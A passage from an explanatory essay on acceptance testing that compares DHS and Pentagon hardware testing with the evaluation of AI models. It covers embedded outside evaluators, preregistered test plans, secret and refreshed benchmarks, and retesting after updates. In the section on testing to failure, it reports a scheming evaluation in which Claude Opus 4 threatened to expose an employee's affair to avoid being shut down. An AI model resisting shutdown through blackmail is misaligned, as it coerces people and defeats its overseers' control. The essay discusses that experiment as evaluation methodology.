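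Eleven of the 14 had done some operational testing. Some had failed a requirement, such as an immigration system that broke down too often. Others had not tested a requirement, or could not test it yet because they were delivering the system in stages. The Coast Guard's largest new patrol ship had met 12 of 19 requirements. On three of the other seven, the Coast Guard and its test agent disagreed about what the requirement for launching small boats in rough seas meant. A ship can do useful work before they settle that, so a DHS system could be among the 14 and still be useful.

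The department lacked a rule linking the result to a consequence. None of the 26 programmes had reported a performance breach, the formal notice that a system has fallen short, because DHS policy did not make clear when an unmet requirement counted as one.

DHS has its own test office, whose assessments influenced decisions about programmes. GAO's *Homeland Security Acquisitions* (2019) found that programmes generally got approval to proceed, but with conditions in more than half the cases GAO reviewed. Since June 2015, according to GAO, the assessments have had to state whether a programme met its key requirements, which makes a failure harder to overlook. But the office was short of staff, and it concentrated on programmes already in testing. It could not help those at an early stage, when faults are cheaper to fix. DHS has since carried out all five of GAO's recommendations, including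 a review of the office's workforce.

GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) has the most recent figures. Of 27 programmes, nine had met all their key requirements by September 2025 and three had met at least one but not all. According to GAO, the other 15 had not started testing. These figures don't show a trend, because the programmes GAO chose in 2017 and 2026 only partly overlap.

Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, one of several programmes in both reviews, supplies software that looks for security weaknesses in civilian agencies' networks. It had met none of its key requirements in 2017 and still had not shown that it met any in 2025, nine years after its first part went into use. Officials said they could not run operational tests on another agency's network without permission, which no agency had given. An early assessment on DHS's own networks was fairly positive, so the software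 may work well, but even an independent tester cannot establish that without access to the system.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Evaluators can test a finished model's answers from outside, but working inside the company also lets them watch the model's training, talk to staff and investigate how an incident happened.

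Anthropic first named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

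In hardware testing, too, the organisation under test normally pays. At DHS, the programme manager funds the tests, but the agent who runs them must be independent of the manager, the developer and the users. The department's test director must also approve the agent and the test plan. Anthropic both chose Faculty and pays it. An evaluator that hopes for more consulting work has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

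The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text. But details a company regards as trade secrets can also be evidence about a model's risk.

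On 15 October Anthropic announced a better arrangement with METR, the non-profit that had tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model design, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff, by contrast, had to approve METR's account of Sol.

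METR was the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information than METR but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish. A favourable report from an evaluator at the lowest level is weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

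OpenAI was slower, and its dealings with evaluators were more contentious. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so their access would be less useful if staff believed that talking to them was dangerous, even if that belief were mistaken.

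Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner has a legal right of entry, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company. METR also can't stop a release. The Pentagon's test office can't block a purchase either, but it reports to Congress, which controls the money and has used that power, for example over the radiation portals.

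### Fixed procedures and recorded changes

Setting a procedure before a test makes later changes visible if testers keep the original wording. Testers at SBInet kept some of it when they rewrote steps.

Records of earlier goals are useful for the same reason. In GAO's 2026 assessment of DHS, 18 of the 19 programmes with approved goals for cost, schedule and performance were meeting them. But 15 of the 19 had revised those goals, 11 of them at least three times, and the approved costs had risen by 26 per cent overall. Some revisions were justified, such as the increase in the patrol ship budget after Congress asked for more ships. Readers can tell these from the others only by comparing the first version of the goals with the latest.

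AI testers can specify a test procedure more completely than hardware testers can, because most of it is software. Before the first run, they can write down the model version, the questions, the harness, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the threshold. They can then publish a hash of this plan, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one character of the plan would change the hash, but nobody can practically work out the plan from the hash. When the testers release the plan after the test, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. Such a plan would have settled in advance which of METR's three figures for Sol counted.

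A hash doesn't stop a developer from registering ten plans and revealing only the one that worked, so the registry has to list every plan publicly and show which ones have no reported result. If testers later discover a faulty question, they can report the score under the original plan first, then a corrected score beside it with the reason for the change.

The best evidence for this kind of preregistration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed in the same period. Ordinary care improved, for example, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the fall is large, and it is plausibly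 due in part to researchers no longer being free to choose their main outcome afterwards. Registration spread in medicine because funders and journals could insist on it, whereas an AI company can publish a score on its own website without needing either.

### Secret questions and refreshed sets

Keeping test items secret prevents suppliers from preparing for them, as long as the items are unfamiliar. The special tests of the radiation portals were meant to be blind, but used some materials that the contractors handled every day. NIST does better with face recognition because it runs the software itself on images that developers never see.

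Testers of the leading AI models usually have to send their secret questions to the developer's computers. They can make the developer promise not to keep the questions, but cannot easily check that it has deleted them. Placing testers inside the company doesn't solve this. METR's staff at Anthropic use company computers, so any private questions they bring would still pass through the company's equipment.

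Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. FrontierMath's problems were private, and 42 per cent of them needed correction. A compromise is to let auditors who have agreed not to disclose the questions check a random sample. The sample can be small. If 42 per cent of problems are faulty, the chance that ten random ones are all sound is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4 per cent. If auditors check 50 and find no fault, they can be about 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the fault rate is below 6 per cent. Both calculations assume that the auditors recognise a fault when they see one, which is hard in research mathematics. The benchmark's owner can then publish the checked questions, so that everyone can judge the audit, and replace them with new ones.

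Replacing questions regularly also limits the damage from leaks, and a new set can show whether models had learned the old one. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote more than 1,000 arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a well-known public set, in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse on them. Most of the leading models of the time showed little or no fall, so testers can also use a new set to clear a model of suspicion.

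Small differences between a model's scores on an old and a new set mean little, however. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, its score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.9. A fall of 5 points could be due to chance, or the new questions could be harder. Testers can check whether the sets differ in difficulty by using older models that finished training before either set existed, since those models should do about equally well on both if the difficulty is the same.

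Replacing a benchmark's questions costs money each time, and hard questions cost the most. School arithmetic questions are cheap to replace, but an expert has to write each FrontierMath problem and other experts have to check it. The expense limits how often a benchmark's owner can refresh the tests that matter most for advanced models.

### Testing to the point of failure

A test that a system passes easily doesn't show how close the system is to failing. The improved portal tests of 2008 dealt with this by including loads on which both the old and new machines always failed.

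DHS has also ignored signs of failure and left out of testing conditions that might have caused it. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2011) describes machines that blew air at airline passengers to detect traces of explosives. Tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable in airports. The Transportation Security Administration deployed the machines anyway, then stopped deploying them in June 2006 because they performed poorly and were expensive to install. In another case, DHS planned tests of security devices for shipping containers that omitted some of the uses it was considering, including use during parts of a container's journey.

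A machine's limit is often easy to find because the test conditions have a natural order. If a radiation portal can't detect a source behind ten centimetres of steel, it won't detect one behind twenty. A tester can start in the middle and halve the remaining range after each result. With 100 levels of shielding and reliable results, seven tests are enough to find the limit, because they can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities.

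Most kinds of chatbot failure have no such order. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language, or change its answer because of one word. A tester can't infer from one failure where the others are, so halving the range doesn't work. With its time horizon, METR tries to supply an order by arranging tasks by length, but it has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably.

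AI testers therefore search for failures by trial and error. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. To get this result, the researchers had closed off other options one by one. If a model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they could add that the chief executive was on a plane.

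This reverses what happened with SBInet, because here the testers adjusted the test until the system failed. The method works well for showing that a failure can happen, which was the researchers' aim, but it cannot show how often the failure will happen in use. Britain's AI Security Institute complained in July 2025 that many such evaluations rested on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that people often exaggerated what the results meant. A control here could be the same emails without the shutdown, to see whether the model makes threats anyway.

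Both kinds of test are useful if testers keep them separate. Testers can first search freely for a failure. Then they can settle on the scenario, write new versions that nobody has adjusted, and count how often the model fails in those versions.

### Checking that the tested system is the delivered one

Helmet buyers rely on the lot test because two helmets from one factory can differ. Without such a check, a buyer may get a product that differs from the one tested. The TSA's early evidence on its airport machines, for example, came from older models than the ones it installed.

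Users can also alter a system after delivery, in which case even a perfect test of the original does not cover the version in use. Some agencies changed the security software from Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation without telling the programme, which left the software wrongly configured and affected its data.

AI developers have an advantage here because copies of a model's weights can be identical. Matching hashes prove that the deployed weights are the same as the tested ones, which no lot test can do for helmets. But customers normally send requests to the developer's computers and never see the weights. The service's instructions, filters, tools and reasoning effort can also each change the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

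Public evaluations mostly rely on the developer's word, such as the written confirmation that Chatbot Arena requires. Embedded evaluators with access to the live service could check more reliably by comparing hashes of its weights, standard instructions and filter settings with those of the tested model. They could then publish a statement that the two match without disclosing the contents. This would take little effort, and Anthropic's restriction on sharing the design of its models would not prevent it, because a hash does not reveal the design.

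### Retesting after a change

A passing result can become outdated when either the system or the requirement changes. In 2005 the TSA raised its standard for machines that detect explosives. In July 2011 GAO reported that some machines in use were still set to the 1998 standard. They had passed the test that applied when the TSA bought them.

Testing that continues after a product passes can catch such problems. The TSA's newer scanners for carry-on bags met all four of their key requirements in one annual review but only three in the next, because two configurations no longer met the requirement for resisting cyberattacks.

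The Pentagon applies the same principle to learning systems in weapons. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons. If a weapon's behaviour later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to show that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. The rule is sound, but the office that oversees operational testing has lost half its civilian posts since the directive came out. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the armed forces' test policies require repeated testing and involve testers earlier. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

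Retesting a general-purpose model is harder than retesting hardware because a small change can affect any of the model's behavior. An engineer who strengthens a camera bracket knows which tests to repeat, but a developer who trains a model to be more polite may also change how it handles medical questions or requests for malware, and can't tell in advance which tests are safe to skip.

The number of tests needed depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the old and new versions, and n the number of prompts for each. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference with an ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level, the tester needs roughly:

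$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 prompts for each version. A program can grade the answers in minutes if they are easy to check. If a person needs five minutes for each one, grading takes about 190 hours per version and covers only one kind of failure. Developers can therefore run automatic tests after every update, but not expert reviews or laboratory studies. If an outside evaluator needs two months to assess a model that the developer replaces after three, users have an assessed model only a third of the time, unless the developer delays the release.

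### What a general-purpose model lacks

Even with all six safeguards, an acceptance test needs a statement of what the system is for. A combat helmet has to stop certain bullets at certain speeds, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a complete list of requirements to test, because the model has to help with whatever people ask.

A general-purpose model also has no defined set of inputs for testers to sample. The closest substitute is a random sample of past conversations. Testers can use one to estimate how often the model makes common mistakes, but it will contain few attempts to build a weapon and no uses that people have not yet invented. Privacy rules may also prevent outsiders from seeing the conversations.

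A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Arithmetic word problems, for example, test reading as well as arithmetic. A model can fail by misreading the question or pass by reproducing a memorized answer, and in either case the score doesn't measure its arithmetic.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. The other scores may still be right, but readers can't tell whether a small lead is more than chance. A review of this kind also cannot show how accurately each score reflects the ability being tested, because that would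 require a better measure to compare it with.

Hardware tests have the same weakness in a milder form, since the penetration rate in the helmet test has no established link to head injuries. But helmet testers at least fire real bullets at real helmets, while answering multiple-choice questions on biology is very different from working in a laboratory.

The safeguards transfer much better when a model is tested for one particular use. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise discharge letters. The hospital can define a serious error, draw letters at random from its own files, have doctors grade the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them, and set the threshold beforehand. If 300 summaries contained no serious errors, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At ten minutes each, the grading would take 50 hours,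 and the hospital would have to repeat it after a significant update. The Pentagon's directive depends on a similar restriction, because an autonomous weapon has a defined mission and a commander responsible for where and when to use it.

A hospital's test of a model does not show whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. No customer has a representative sample of such requests, and the people at risk have no part in the purchase, so developers, outside evaluators and governments must keep doing that part of the testing.
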